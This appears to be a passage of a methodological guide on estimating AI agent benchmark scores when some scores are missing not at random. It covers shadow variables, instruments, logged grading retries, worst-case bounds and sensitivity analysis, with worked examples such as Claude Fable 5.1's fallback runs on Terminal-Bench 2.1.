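| 0.878, 0.667 (correct) | 0.50, 0.25 (correct) | 9 (correct) | 0.600 |
| 0.803, 0.803 | 0.50, 0.25 (correct) | 9 (correct) | 0.600 |
| 0.878, 0.667 (correct) | 0.33, 0.33 | 9 (correct) | 0.600 |
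| 0.803, 0.803 | 0.33, 0.33 | 9 (correct) | 0.624 |
| 0.878, 0.667 (correct) | 0.50, 0.25 (correct) | 1 | 0.772 |

One of the two baseline models can be wrong, but the odds ratio must be right. In the last row, the odds ratio is wrong, and the estimate is as bad as the ordinary doubly robust one even though both baseline models are perfect.

Some earlier estimators of this kind, including one that Vansteelandt, Rotnitzky and Robins published in 2007, treated the odds ratio as known. The observed scores alone can't determine it, so estimating it takes at least one more equation, which can come from a shadow variable, an instrument or a record of repeated attempts to get a score.

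### Shadow variables

A *shadow variable* Z is something the evaluators have for every run. It is related to the score at fixed X. But once X and the score are both fixed, it is unrelated to whether the run gets a score:

$$P(R=1\mid X,Y,Z)=P(R=1\mid X,Y)$$

Miao, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Geng use a study of children's mental health in Connecticut as an example. Some teachers did not return their assessment of a pupil, and whether they did may have depended on what they thought of the child. Every child also had a parent's report, which probably resembles the teacher's assessment but is unlikely to affect whether a teacher with a given opinion responds.

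In Case B, suppose a second AI model has scores on all 500 of the same hard tasks. It succeeds on 80% of the tasks where the tested agent succeeds and on 20% of those where the agent fails.

| Tested agent's runs | Second model succeeded | Second model failed |
|---|---|---|
| Scored successes | 120 | 30 |
| Scored failures | 15 | 60 |
| Unscored runs | 85 | 190 |

The evaluators can calculate the 80% and the 20% from the scored runs. If Z is a valid shadow variable, both percentages also apply to the unscored runs. With N successes among the 275 unscored runs, the second model should succeed on 0.8N + 0.2(275 − N) of those tasks. Setting this equal to 85 gives N = 50, the true number. The odds of success are 2 among scored runs and 50/225 among unscored runs, so the odds ratio is 9.

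The calculation divides by 0.6, the difference between 80% and 20%, so chance variation in the count of 85 gives N a standard deviation of about 11. If the second model's success rates were 55% and 45% instead, the divisor would be 0.1 and the standard deviation would be about 80, making the estimate useless for a group of 275 runs.

A binary score needs only a binary shadow variable. A score with three levels needs one with more levels, and a continuous score generally needs a continuous shadow variable plus further conditions. The general requirement, called *completeness*, is that Z must vary with Y in enough ways to distinguish every possible distribution of the missing scores.

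With covariates, the analyst finds the odds ratio by solving an equation that makes the weighted scored runs reproduce the known total of Z over all runs. The equation uses Z because the total score of all runs is unknown. On the hard runs, the weighted total of Z is 120/0.75 + 15/0.25 = 220, which matches the second model's 220 successes. The doubly robust version first subtracts a prediction of Z for unscored runs, which makes the estimated odds ratio doubly robust as well.

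Miao and colleagues simulated 1,000 data sets in each of four scenarios, with 40% to 45% of scores missing. The odds-ratio model was correct in all four scenarios. The table shows how often the 95% confidence intervals contained the true mean in samples of 1,500.

| Baseline models | Doubly robust | Weighting | Outcome regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 94.7% | 94.3% | 93.4% |
| Only the propensity model wrong | 95.1% | 35.9% | 94.4% |
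| Only the outcome model wrong | 95.9% | 94.3% | 1.3% |
| Both wrong | 44.1% | 41.0% | 0.5% |

When both baseline models were wrong, 76.2% of the doubly robust intervals contained the true value in samples of 500. Coverage was worse in larger samples because the intervals narrowed but the bias did not shrink. A regression that assumed the data were missing at random was biased in every scenario.

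The follow-up paper by Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen adds two estimators with the same double robustness, one of which always gives an estimate within the range of possible values. The paper also proposes checking each baseline model by adding an extra term and testing whether its fitted coefficient differs from zero by more than chance allows. The check can miss some errors, and it assumes that the odds-ratio model is right.

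Miao, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Geng also applied their method to a survey of 3,126 Chinese households, of which 596 did not give the current price of their home. They used the original price as the shadow variable. The estimated mean of the log price was 2.693 under MAR and 2.595 with the shadow variable, which makes the typical price about 9% lower. The fitted odds ratio implies that owners of cheaper homes were less likely to answer. But the original price may not be a valid shadow variable. For two homes worth the same today, an original price close to the current one suggests a recent purchase, and recent buyers are more likely to know what their home is worth.

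Li and Mu (2026), in *Semiparametric Difference-in-Differences Estimation With Missing Not at Random Data*, extend the approach to studies that compare changes over time in a treated group and an untreated group. The shadow variable must predict the *change* in the outcome. The missingness model must be correct, along with at least one of the treatment and outcome models. They use the method to estimate whether a birth after China relaxed its family-size policy increased household debt, with urban or rural registration as the shadow variable. The estimated effect on log debt falls from 0.584 under MAR to 0.234, but both confidence intervals include zero. Registration correlates at only −0.037 with the change in debt, so it carries little information.

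### Proposal: another model's score as a shadow variable

Evaluations could use a second AI model as in the example, though this is a proposal and not an established method. Evaluators often have other models' scores on the same tasks, and these scores usually predict success. Whether these scores are unrelated to missingness, given the tested agent's own score, depends on why the agent's scores are missing.

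Task length is the main threat. If long tasks time out more often and the second model also does worse on them, that model might succeed on 12% of the tasks among the tested agent's unscored failures instead of 20%. It would then have 67 successes on the unscored runs' tasks instead of 85, and the calculation would give 20 hidden successes instead of 50. The estimated success rate on hard tasks would be 34%, which is below the true 40% but much closer to it than the 66.7% that MAR implies.

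Evaluators can add task length to X, but not the exact task, because the second model's score would then be the same for every run at a given X. Averaging several attempts by the second model would not help, since the average is also fixed for each task. A shadow variable has to vary among tasks that share the same covariates, so unrecorded differences between those tasks may also affect missingness. The method also fails if the second model has similar safeguards and lacks scores on the same tasks.

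When the missing score is a human rating, an automated rating of the transcript may work better. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) proposes this for customer-service conversations in which many customers leave no rating. The method does not require the language model's rating to be accurate. It also drops the completeness assumption, and so gives a range of possible means instead of a single estimate. In experiments that combined real conversations with simulated data, the ranges were about 89% narrower than those computed without the automated ratings. Given the customer's true rating, the automated ratings also added little or nothing to predictions of who left a rating, as the shadow-variable assumption requires.

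This works only with complete transcripts. If a run stopped halfway, the automated grader rates only half a transcript, so its rating depends directly on R. A rating of every run at the same early checkpoint would probably predict which runs stop, so it would belong in the model of whether a run continues, not as a shadow variable. If a human grader declines to read a disturbing transcript, an automated rating that is affected by the same material may not be a valid shadow variable either.

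### Instruments

An *instrument* affects whether the score is observed but is unrelated to the score at fixed X. In surveys, an interviewer's experience can serve as an instrument if the organisers assign interviewers at random. Experienced interviewers may persuade more people to take an HIV test, but they don't affect who has HIV.

Suppose evaluators run 1,000 hard tasks from Case B and give extra grading capacity to a random half of the finished runs. The agent's success rate is 40% in both halves.

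| Grading capacity | Runs | Scored successes | Scored failures | Success rate among scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 500 | 150 | 75 | 66.7% |
| Extra | 500 | 180 | 150 | 54.5% |

If scores were MAR, the two success rates would differ only by noise. The gap between them is therefore evidence against MAR, and the evaluators could not have obtained this evidence without an instrument.

The instrument does not yet determine the success rate. Each half must contain the same number of successes, apart from chance, but any number from 180 to 350 is compatible with the table. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2016) explain this in *Semiparametric Estimation with Data Missing Not at Random Using an Instrumental Variable* by counting six unknown quantities but only five equations when the score and the instrument are both binary.

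They show that it is enough to also assume that the odds ratio of observation is the same at every value of the instrument. In the table, this holds only with 200 successes per half, where the odds ratio is 9 in both halves. With 250 successes per half, the odds ratio would be 3.5 with ordinary capacity and 1.7 with extra capacity. So if extra capacity really reduced the odds ratio by this much, the true success rate would be 50%, but the method would still return 40%.

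Bailey (2025) explains this assumption for opinion polls in *Countering Non-Ignorable Nonresponse in Survey Models with Randomized Response Instruments*. A pollster might randomly offer some people more encouragement to respond. Approval of the president may affect who answers, as long as its effect is the same with and without the encouragement. If the encouragement attracted only supporters, the method could do worse than one that assumes MAR. In a 2019 survey of American adults, Bailey estimated support for Donald Trump in the Midwest at 10 percentage points above the conventionally weighted figure. He cautions that a difference like this could come from MNAR responses or from a bad instrument.

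Sun and colleagues' doubly robust estimator requires correct models of the odds ratio and of how the instrument depends on the covariates. It also requires that either the baseline propensity model or the outcome model for scored cases be correct, but not both. In simulated samples of 5,000, about 95% of its confidence intervals contained the true mean when one of those two models was wrong. Coverage was only 50.1% for weighting with a wrong propensity model and 29.9% for outcome regression with a wrong outcome model. Sun and colleagues did not report a scenario with both models wrong.

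They applied their method to a household survey in Mochudi, Botswana, where 4,045 of 4,997 adults had an HIV test result. The complete-case estimate of prevalence was 21.4%, with a 95% interval from 20.2% to 22.7%. With the interviewers' gender, age and experience as instruments, the doubly robust estimate was 25.8%, with an interval from 17.4% to 34.2%. The estimated odds ratio suggests that people with HIV were less likely to take the test, but its interval includes 1, the value under MAR. The doubly robust interval for prevalence is almost seven times as wide as the complete-case one because the doubly robust analysis does not assume that the odds ratio is 1.

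Sun, Miao and Wickramarachchi (2023), in *On Doubly Robust Estimation with Nonignorable Missing Data Using Instrumental Variables*, found a flaw in the claim of double robustness. The instrument must be unrelated to the score among all cases, scored and unscored. That requirement ties the baseline propensity to the outcome model for scored cases, so choosing one restricts the other. An analyst who specifies them separately may choose two models that cannot both be true, and may not have two independent chances of being right.

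The 2023 estimator models the score in the whole population instead of among scored cases. The baseline propensity must now be correct, along with either the instrument model or the outcome model. Neither estimator is better in every case. In samples of 5,000, a wrong instrument model gave the 2016 estimator a bias of 0.090 and the 2023 estimator a bias of 0.001. A wrong baseline propensity gave biases of 0.013 and 0.044, respectively. Evaluators who randomise the instrument know its distribution, so they can avoid the wrong instrument model that biased the 2016 estimator most.

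### Proposal: randomised scoring capacity as an instrument

Evaluators could create an instrument by randomising how hard they try to score each finished run. For example, they could allow one request to an automated grader for some runs and five for others, or give some human graders a shorter queue. The agent has already finished, so the assignment cannot affect its work. This too is a proposal, and it can help only with scores that go missing during grading.

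The extra effort must not change the verdict, so reading time is a bad choice. A grader with more time to study a program may find a bug that a hurried grader would miss. The number of requests is safer if the evaluators keep the first readable verdict.

The odds ratio also has to stay the same. If the first request fails mostly from random formatting errors, but the remaining gaps come from a safeguard that reacts to successful answers, extra requests will recover scores for more failed runs than successful ones and change the odds ratio. Evaluators who can get a verdict for every run in a random follow-up sample should do that instead, because it needs no assumption about the odds ratio. An instrument is more useful when extra effort recovers only some of the scores.

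A randomised time limit can be a poor instrument, because a longer limit can change whether the agent succeeds as well as reduce the number of unfinished runs. Suppose the longer limit raises the true success rate on hard tasks from 40% to 50%. Successful and failed runs still have a 75% and 25% chance of receiving a score under the short limit, and a 90% and 50% chance under the long one. The estimator assumes the success rate is the same under both limits, so it would return about 61%, which is higher than the true rate under either.

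Changing the harness fails for the same reason. It affects how often a model refuses, but it can also change the scores, as it did for GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench. Random assignment makes the groups comparable before the runs start, but the time limit or the harness can still affect the score.

### Callbacks

Survey interviewers often try several times to reach the same person and record which attempt succeeded. These *callback data* show how the mix of responses changes from one attempt to the next. Analysts commonly use them by assuming that people who never respond resemble those who responded late.

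Miao, Li and Sun (2021), in *A stableness of resistance model for nonresponse adjustment with callback data*, assume instead that the odds ratio of observation is the same on the first two attempts. For the second attempt, this odds ratio refers only to people who did not respond to the first. The overall response rate and the effects of the covariates may change between attempts, and later attempts can follow any pattern. Alho's 1990 logistic model assumed that both the covariates and the outcome had the same effects on every attempt.

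Suppose a grader makes two attempts to score each of 1,000 hard runs, 400 of which are successes.

| | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Scored on the first attempt | 300 | 150 |
| Scored on the second attempt | 50 | 45 |
| Never scored | 50 | 405 |

The evaluators see the first two rows and know that 455 runs have no score. If they assume that those runs resemble the ones scored on the second attempt, they estimate a success rate of 58.9%. If they instead assume that the odds ratio is the same on both attempts, the only split of the 455 runs that fits is 50 successes and 405 failures. This split gives an odds ratio of 9 on both attempts and an estimated success rate of 40%. Miao, Li and Sun prove that the solution is also unique for continuous outcomes and any kind of covariates, provided that every case has some chance of a response on each attempt.

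Their doubly robust estimator needs correct models of the odds ratio and of the baseline propensity on the first attempt. It also needs a correct model of either the baseline propensity on the second attempt or the distribution of outcomes obtained on that attempt. If the first-attempt model is wrong, getting the second-attempt models right generally does not fix the estimate. In simulated samples of 3,000, about 95% of the confidence intervals contained the true mean when at least one of the second-attempt models was right, but only 30% did when both were wrong. For methods that assumed data were missing at random, coverage never exceeded 37%, even with the number of attempts as a covariate.

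Miao and colleagues applied the method to 9,709 households in the 2018 US Consumer Expenditure Survey, 4,430 of which never responded. Their estimate of typical housing expenditure is about 9% higher than the complete-case figure, because households with high housing costs were less likely to respond. They grouped the first two calls into one stage and all later calls, up to about 30, into another. This grouping makes one of their assumptions harder to defend, since they consider it most plausible when contacts happen close together. They report that mild violations do not change the main finding.

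### Proposal: logged retries as callbacks

Many evaluation systems already retry failed grading requests, so a log of those retries could serve as callback data, though this is only a proposal. Each retry must grade the same transcript, not a new attempt at the task. The grader, prompt and settings should also stay the same, because switching to a more permissive grader could change the odds ratio.

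Even an unchanged grader can break the assumption. Suppose 400 of 1,000 hard runs are successes, and on each attempt the grader returns a usable verdict half the time for any success and for 200 of the 600 failures. It never returns a verdict for the other 400 failures, perhaps because their transcripts contain something that always triggers a refusal. The first attempt then scores 200 successes and 100 failures, and a second attempt on the unscored runs scores another 100 successes and 50 failures.

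The ratio is 2 to 1 both times, so the data look exactly as they would under MAR, and the estimator gives an odds ratio of 1 and a success rate of 66.7%. The true odds ratio is 5 on the first attempt and rises to 9 on the second, because the failures that the grader can handle are used up while the others remain. The odds ratios are always equal under MAR, so callback data provide a valid test of MAR, as Miao, Li and Sun point out. But the test can miss a violation, as it would in this example however many runs the evaluators had.

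More retries would also reveal the problem. The first two attempts yield 300 and 150 scores, and a third and fourth would yield 75 and about 37. However many retries were made, 400 runs would never get a score. Evaluators who see this decline should send a random sample of the transcripts that are still unscored to a person or a different grader.

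## Bounds and sensitivity analysis

Evaluators often have no shadow variable, instrument or usable log of retries, so their data do not determine the odds ratio of observation. They can still calculate how far the missing scores could move the result. *Worst-case bounds* give this range without any assumption about why scores are missing. A *sensitivity analysis* narrows the range by trying several assumptions and reporting the estimate under each.

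### Worst-case bounds

When scores are 0 or 1, evaluators can set every missing score to 0 and compute the mean, then set every missing score to 1 and compute it again. The true mean has to lie between the two results:

$$P(R=1)\,E[Y\mid R=1]\;\le\; E[Y]\;\le\; P(R=1)\,E[Y\mid R=1]+P(R=0)$$

In Case B, 510 of the 1,000 runs are known successes and 365 have no score, so the bounds are 0.510 and 0.875. Their width is always the share of runs without a score. The true mean of 0.600 lies inside them, but so does the misleading doubly robust estimate of 0.772. Adjusting for difficulty doesn't narrow the bounds, because the data allow every missing run to be a success at both levels of difficulty.

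Horowitz and Manski (1995) point out that without untestable assumptions, analysts usually can't determine a population statistic exactly when there is nonresponse, but they can still bound it. Jiang and Ding (2018), in *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification*, trace this approach to William Cochran's 1953 work on surveys, and note that Cochran abandoned it because the bounds were often too wide to be useful.

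Comparisons have wider bounds than single scores. The lower bound for model A's lead over model B sets A's missing scores to 0 and B's to 1, and the upper bound does the reverse, so the width is the sum of the two models' shares of missing scores. Rubinstein, Agniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness*, give an example where a treatment raises a risk by 17 percentage points and about 21% of outcomes are missing. The bounds run from −7 to +35 points, so they don't show whether the treatment raises the risk.

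### Claude Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports results with two older models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, as fallbacks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, 23 of 267 runs used a fallback. The score was 85.02% with the fallback answers included and 79.03% with those 23 runs counted as failures.

Neither figure is what Fable 5.1 would have scored alone if no safeguard had stopped it. If that is the target, the 23 runs have missing scores. Vals AI did not publish bounds for it, but they follow from the published figures:

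- A score of 79.03% is 211 successes in 267 runs. All 211 came from the 244 runs without a fallback, so Fable 5.1 succeeded in 86.5% of those.
- If it had failed the other 23 runs, its score would be 211/267, or 79.0%.
- If it had succeeded in all 23, its score would be 234/267, or 87.6%.

The next table compares these derived bounds with other models' scores from Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026). The last two columns are also derived, assuming the other models' scores are complete.

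| Model | Published score | Successes in 267 runs | Successes Fable 5.1 would need in its 23 missing runs to finish ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.64% | 234 | Impossible (23 would tie) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.27% | 233 | 23 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.77% | 229 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.64% | 226 | 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.03% | 211 | 1 |
| Grok 4.6 | 78.28% | 209 | 0 |

Fable 5.1 scores higher than Grok 4.6 whatever would have happened in the missing runs, and it cannot score higher than Opus 5.5. The bounds don't determine whether it scores higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. If the missing runs resembled the others, Fable 5.1 would have succeeded in about 20 of them and scored higher. The fallback models succeeded in 16, so Fable 5.1's published score of 85.02% is lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

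On the same benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 2.1* ranks Fable 5.1 with a fallback first at 91.4%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 89.9%. This 1.5-percentage-point lead is less than a fifth of the share of runs that used a fallback in Vals AI's test, so a modest difference between Fable 5.1 and its fallback could erase it.

Bounds are too wide to be of much use when most scores are missing. On SRE Bench, another benchmark in Vals AI's suite, 195 of Fable 5.1's 262 runs used a fallback. The score was 10.69% (28 successes) with those runs counted as failures. The bounds derived from these counts for Fable 5.1 alone are 10.7% and 85.1%.

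### Publishing both bounds

*AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes worst-case bounds in its reporting plan. The researchers tested 15 open-weight models on 24 kinds of synthetic task, such as rebooking a train journey or matching invoices. If an infrastructure fault leaves a run without a score, they rerun it. If the rerun has no score either, they publish two results, one counting the run as a failure and one counting it as a success. To compare two test conditions, they set the missing score to 0 in one condition and 1 in the other, then swap the values. They count an agent that uses up its token budget as a failure, not as a missing score.

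All 1,080 runs ended up with scores, so the two bounds were equal and the rule has yet to make a difference. Its effect would also depend on the choice of target. For one model, 60 of 72 runs ended because the inference server did not recognise the format of the model's last tool call. Zhu and colleagues keep the scores of these runs because they are evaluating the model together with its software. If the target were the model's performance with a parser that recognised this format, those 60 scores would be missing and the bounds for all 72 runs would be 83 percentage points apart.

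Other benchmarks publish only one number. *JMed48k* counts every missing answer as wrong, so it reports only the lower bound. *WebCoderBench* (2026), which tests models on building web applications, leaves unscorable cases out of its averages on the grounds that models have similar numbers of them. This could still bias some models' averages more than others', because some of these cases are pages that never finish loading, and one model's unscorable pages may be worse than another's.

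### Rare misbehaviour

Suppose a safety evaluation of 1,000 runs flags 5 for misbehaviour, clears 945 and has no verdict on the other 50. The misbehaviour rate is then between 0.5% and 5.5%, so the highest possible rate is eleven times the lowest.

If the developer's limit is 1%, five cases of misbehaviour among the 50 missing runs would reach it. The misbehaviour rate would then be 10% in the missing runs and 0.5% in the scored runs, which corresponds to an odds ratio of observation of about 1/21. A difference this large is plausible because safeguards can produce a much larger one. In the earlier example of a monitor that interrupted most misbehaving runs, the odds ratio was 1/196.

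### Using what is known about the missing runs

Evaluators can narrow the bounds if they know why individual scores are missing. Jiang and Ding separate the causes that may depend on the outcome from those that do not. They studied an HIV survey in rural Malawi, where some people refused a test or were in hospital, and others had moved away. They cut the width of the bounds by more than half by assuming that HIV was as common among the people who had moved as among everyone else.

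In the safety example, suppose that 40 of the 50 missing runs ended in outages before the agent began. If runs lost this way are representative of all runs, evaluators can exclude them and apply the bounds to the remaining 960, which gives a range of 5/960 to 15/960, or 0.5% to 1.6%. To do this, evaluators must record why each run is missing, which is a reason to log grader refusals separately from unreadable verdicts, as Bellibatlu and colleagues do.

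An analyst could also assume that unscored runs succeed no more often than scored runs of the same difficulty. In Case B, this lowers the upper bound from 0.875 to 0.772 and leaves the lower bound at 0.510. The assumption might be reasonable for timeouts, but it is harder to defend for safeguards, which could disproportionately stop runs that would have succeeded or runs that would have failed.

Rubinstein and colleagues also let analysts assume an upper limit on the share of missing outcomes that are missing for reasons related to the outcome. Suppose the evaluators in Case B assume that this share is at most half at each level of difficulty, and that the other missing runs resemble the scored ones. The bounds become 0.641 and 0.824, which exclude the true mean of 0.600. The assumption is false for hard tasks, but the evaluators could not detect this from the observed data.

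A follow-up sample narrows the range without any assumption of this kind. Coppock and colleagues (2017) combine follow-up with worst-case bounds, so the analyst only has to bound the cases still missing afterward. In the earlier follow-up of Case B, where 10 failed attempts left 50 runs unrepresented, the bounds would be about 5 percentage points apart instead of 36.5, before allowing for sampling error.

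### Varying the odds ratio

Worst-case bounds include extreme possibilities, such as every unscored run being a success. Scharfstein, Rotnitzky and Robins (1999) proposed a less extreme method for medical studies in which patients drop out. They assume a value for the strength of the link between the outcome and dropout, estimate the mean, and repeat this over a plausible range of values. They applied the method to ACTG 175, an AIDS trial. Robins, Rotnitzky and Scharfstein extended it in 2000.

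Robins recommends plotting the estimate against the assumed value of the odds ratio. He regards the need to assume a value as a strength of the method. Once evaluators fix the odds ratio, they can use the doubly robust estimators for scores missing not at random.

The table shows the results for Case B, where the true odds ratio is 9. The 95% intervals treat each odds ratio as correct.

| Assumed odds ratio | Success rate of unscored runs (easy, hard) | Estimated mean | 95% interval |
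|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.956, 0.857 | 0.832 | 0.804 to 0.859 |
| 1 (MAR) | 0.878, 0.667 | 0.772 | 0.737 to 0.808 |
| 3 | 0.706, 0.400 | 0.684 | 0.645 to 0.723 |
| 9 | 0.444, 0.182 | 0.600 | 0.563 to 0.637 |
| 27 | 0.211, 0.069 | 0.548 | 0.514 to 0.581 |

The estimate approaches the lower bound of 0.510 as the odds ratio increases without limit, and the upper bound of 0.875 as the odds ratio falls toward zero. Every row fits the observed data equally well.

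The second column matters because odds ratios are hard to judge. Robins calls the log odds ratio "a lousy sensitivity parameter" because subject experts struggle to give a range for it. An engineer who has read the partial transcripts may have no opinion about an odds ratio of 9 but could say whether 18% is a believable success rate for the hard runs that stopped.

### Tipping points

A *tipping point* is the smallest departure from an assumption that would change a conclusion. Suppose the evaluators in Case B want to claim that the agent succeeds on at least 70% of tasks. Under MAR, the whole 95% interval is above 70%. The estimate falls to 70% when the odds ratio reaches about 2.5. At that value, 52% of the unscored runs would have succeeded, compared with the 72% that MAR implies. The lower end of the interval reaches 70% at a smaller odds ratio, about 1.6.

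*A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies* makes the same distinction in a simulated comparison of treatments that uses patient-completed health questionnaires. The analysts lowered the assumed scores of treated patients who had not responded. The estimated benefit disappeared at a reduction of 7.2 points, but the confidence interval already included zero at about 4.7. Recorded differences between responders and nonresponders corresponded to 4 to 6 points, so the paper classifies the result as sensitive.

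When two groups both have missing outcomes, the assumption can fail by a different amount in each. *Estimating treatment effects in clinical studies of Alzheimer's disease* describes the two-way tipping-point analyses planned for the evoke and evoke+ trials. These analyses look for combinations of departures from the assumption that would change the conclusion. Evaluators comparing two AI models could do the same with a grid that has one model's odds ratio on each axis.

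A conclusion is robust if the tipping point is implausibly extreme. For Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, the tipping point is 16 successes in the 23 missing runs, a rate of 70%. Fable 5.1 succeeded in 86.5% of the runs it completed alone, and the fallback models succeeded in exactly 16 of those 23 runs. The claim that Fable 5.1 alone would beat Opus 5 is therefore not very robust.

### Robustness values

The odds ratio describes how missingness depends on the score itself. Analysts can instead imagine an unrecorded variable that affects both success and missingness, such as the agent's choice of approach, and ask how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion. In 2020, Cinelli and Hazlett introduced the *robustness value* to summarize the answer for treatment effects. Zeng and colleagues recommend Cinelli and Hazlett's framework for language model evaluations in which human ratings may not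 be missing at random.

*Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML* (2025), a case study from Booking.com, describes how to interpret the robustness value. An unrecorded variable cannot explain away the estimated effect if its links to the treatment and to the outcome are both weaker than this value. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) adds that a variable with a weaker link to one needs a stronger link to the other to explain away the effect.

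Bjelac, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models*, extend this type of analysis to treatment effects with selectively missing outcomes. Adapted to a mean score, their bound is

$$|\text{bias}| \le S\,\sqrt{\rho_Y}\,\sqrt{\frac{\rho_R}{1-\rho_R}}$$

S is a scale factor that evaluators can compute from the observed data. ρ_Y is the share of the remaining variation in scores that the unrecorded variable explains, and ρ_R is the share of the variation in the correct weights that comes from this variable. To find the robustness value, evaluators set the two shares equal and solve for the value at which the bound becomes large enough to change the conclusion.

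In Case B, S is 0.402, and a bias of 0.072 would lower the estimate to 70%. The robustness value is 0.16, so an unrecorded variable that accounts for less than 16% of each kind of variation cannot lower the estimate that far.

Evaluators may not know whether 16% is a lot. They can *benchmark* it by leaving out a recorded covariate, measuring how much that covariate would have explained, and comparing the two figures. In Case B, task difficulty explains 6.5% of the variation in observed scores and 8.5% of the variation in weights. An unrecorded variable of the same strength could move the estimate by only about 0.03, to 0.741, so the claim looks fairly safe.

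But the claim is false, because the true mean is 0.600. Missingness in Case B depends on success itself. Success explains all of the remaining variation in scores and 18% of the variation in weights, and benchmarking against difficulty does not reveal this. *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (2026) repeats this literature's general warning that the bias from recorded variables need not indicate the bias from unrecorded ones. When missingness may depend on how a run went, it is safer to set ρ_Y to 1, as Cinelli and Hazlett do in a second diagnostic, the extreme scenario analysis. A ρ_R of 3% is then enough to bring the estimate down to 70%.

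### The plausible range is a judgement

Each of these methods requires someone to decide which values are plausible. An evaluator who prefers a high score could choose a narrow range around MAR, and a critic could choose a wide one. In a 1999 comment on the paper by Scharfstein and colleagues, Fan and Zhang warned that different assumptions about dropout can change the results significantly, and they asked analysts to check those assumptions rigorously. Analysts cannot do this with the observed scores. *Nonparametric Sensitivity Analysis for Unobserved Confounding with Survival Outcomes* (2025) acknowledges that a range is hard to justify and uses benchmarking to help.

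The objection is correct, but it applies at least as much to the usual practice. A doubly robust estimate that assumes MAR fixes the odds ratio at exactly 1, which is a stronger judgement than any range that includes 1. Counting all missing runs as failures is also a judgement if the target is success without stops. Sensitivity analysis shows readers how much the result depends on the choice. If evaluators report a tipping point, they don't need to choose a range, because readers can compare the tipping point with their own view. Rubinstein and colleagues suggest tipping points when analysts find it hard to specify a range in advance.

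Outside evidence can also limit the choice. A few follow-ups, scores from similar runs that timed out, or another model's results on the same tasks can suggest how the missing runs might have gone. *DISCERN* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work by AI agents, used another model's results to measure the difficulty of tasks that a Claude Fable model refused. On this measure, the refused tasks averaged 0.309 and the answered ones 0.262, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.47). The paper cautions that this does not establish MAR. Refusals also clustered heavily by task family, with 12 of 32 families entirely refused and 16 never refused. Some easy families were refused, and some hard ones were answered.

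Such evidence makes very large differences in difficulty less likely, but it cannot determine the odds ratio. Evaluators can make their chosen range more credible by fixing it before they see the scores and by publishing the full curve, so readers who disagree can find the result for the odds ratio they prefer.

### Reporting sampling error and missingness

A confidence interval covers sampling error, which more runs would reduce, but not uncertainty about the missing scores. To reduce that uncertainty, evaluators have to recover scores or learn more about why they are missing.

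Suppose the evaluators in Case B consider odds ratios from 1 to 9 plausible. The estimates then run from 0.600 to 0.772. To include sampling error, they can take the lowest lower end and the highest upper end of the 95% intervals across that range, which gives 0.563 to 0.808. If the true odds ratio is between 1 and 9, this combined interval contains the true mean at least 95% of the time. With 100,000 runs, the combined interval would still be 0.596 to 0.776.

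Worst-case bounds need confidence limits too, because evaluators estimate them from a sample. In Case B, the 95% confidence limits for the true mean are about 0.484 and 0.892. In the safety example, allowing for sampling error widens the range from 0.5%–5.5% to roughly 0.2%–7%. Jiang and Ding warn that standard methods, including the bootstrap, can fail when a bound is the largest or smallest of several estimates, and they provide an alternative.

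The bounds established that Fable 5.1 would finish ahead of Grok 4.6 in these 267 runs, but the guaranteed margin is two runs. Because of sampling error, a repeat of the evaluation could easily reverse the order.

For Case B, a full report would give:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Runs planned, scored and missing | 1,000, 635 and 365, with a count for each cause |
| Worst-case bounds | 0.510 to 0.875 |
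| Estimate under MAR, with sampling error | 0.772 (0.737 to 0.808) |
| Estimates for odds ratios from 1 to 9 | 0.600 to 0.772 |
| The same range with sampling error | 0.563 to 0.808 |
| Tipping point for "at least 70%" | Odds ratio of 2.5 (1.6 with sampling error) |

Evaluators should check each claim separately, because it can be clear which system is best even when the scores are uncertain. Qin and Tong (2026), in *What Does an Evaluation License?*, show this for uncertainty about scoring rules. They applied several documented scoring rules to the same results from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on AI agents. Attacks succeeded less often against Gemini 2.0 than against GPT-4o-mini under one rule (20.8% vs. 27.2%), but more often under another (32.0% vs. 19.7%). Claude 3.5 had the lowest attack success rate under every rule they considered.

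If a comparison remains undecided, evaluators can report that instead of forcing a ranking. *ParEvalLayer* (Huang and Shen, 2026) presents a procedure for comparing two agents before an evaluation is complete. It decides whether one agent is better by a required margin, requests more results, or abstains when the budget runs out. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of software repair tasks, too many comparisons were still undecided after 95% of the task outcomes were available. The procedure is designed for tasks not yet run, but evaluators can also abstain when scores are missing. If they were comparing Fable 5.1 alone with GPT-5.6 Sol, they could report no ranking and state that the order depends on whether Fable 5.1 would have succeeded in at least 19 of the 23 missing runs.
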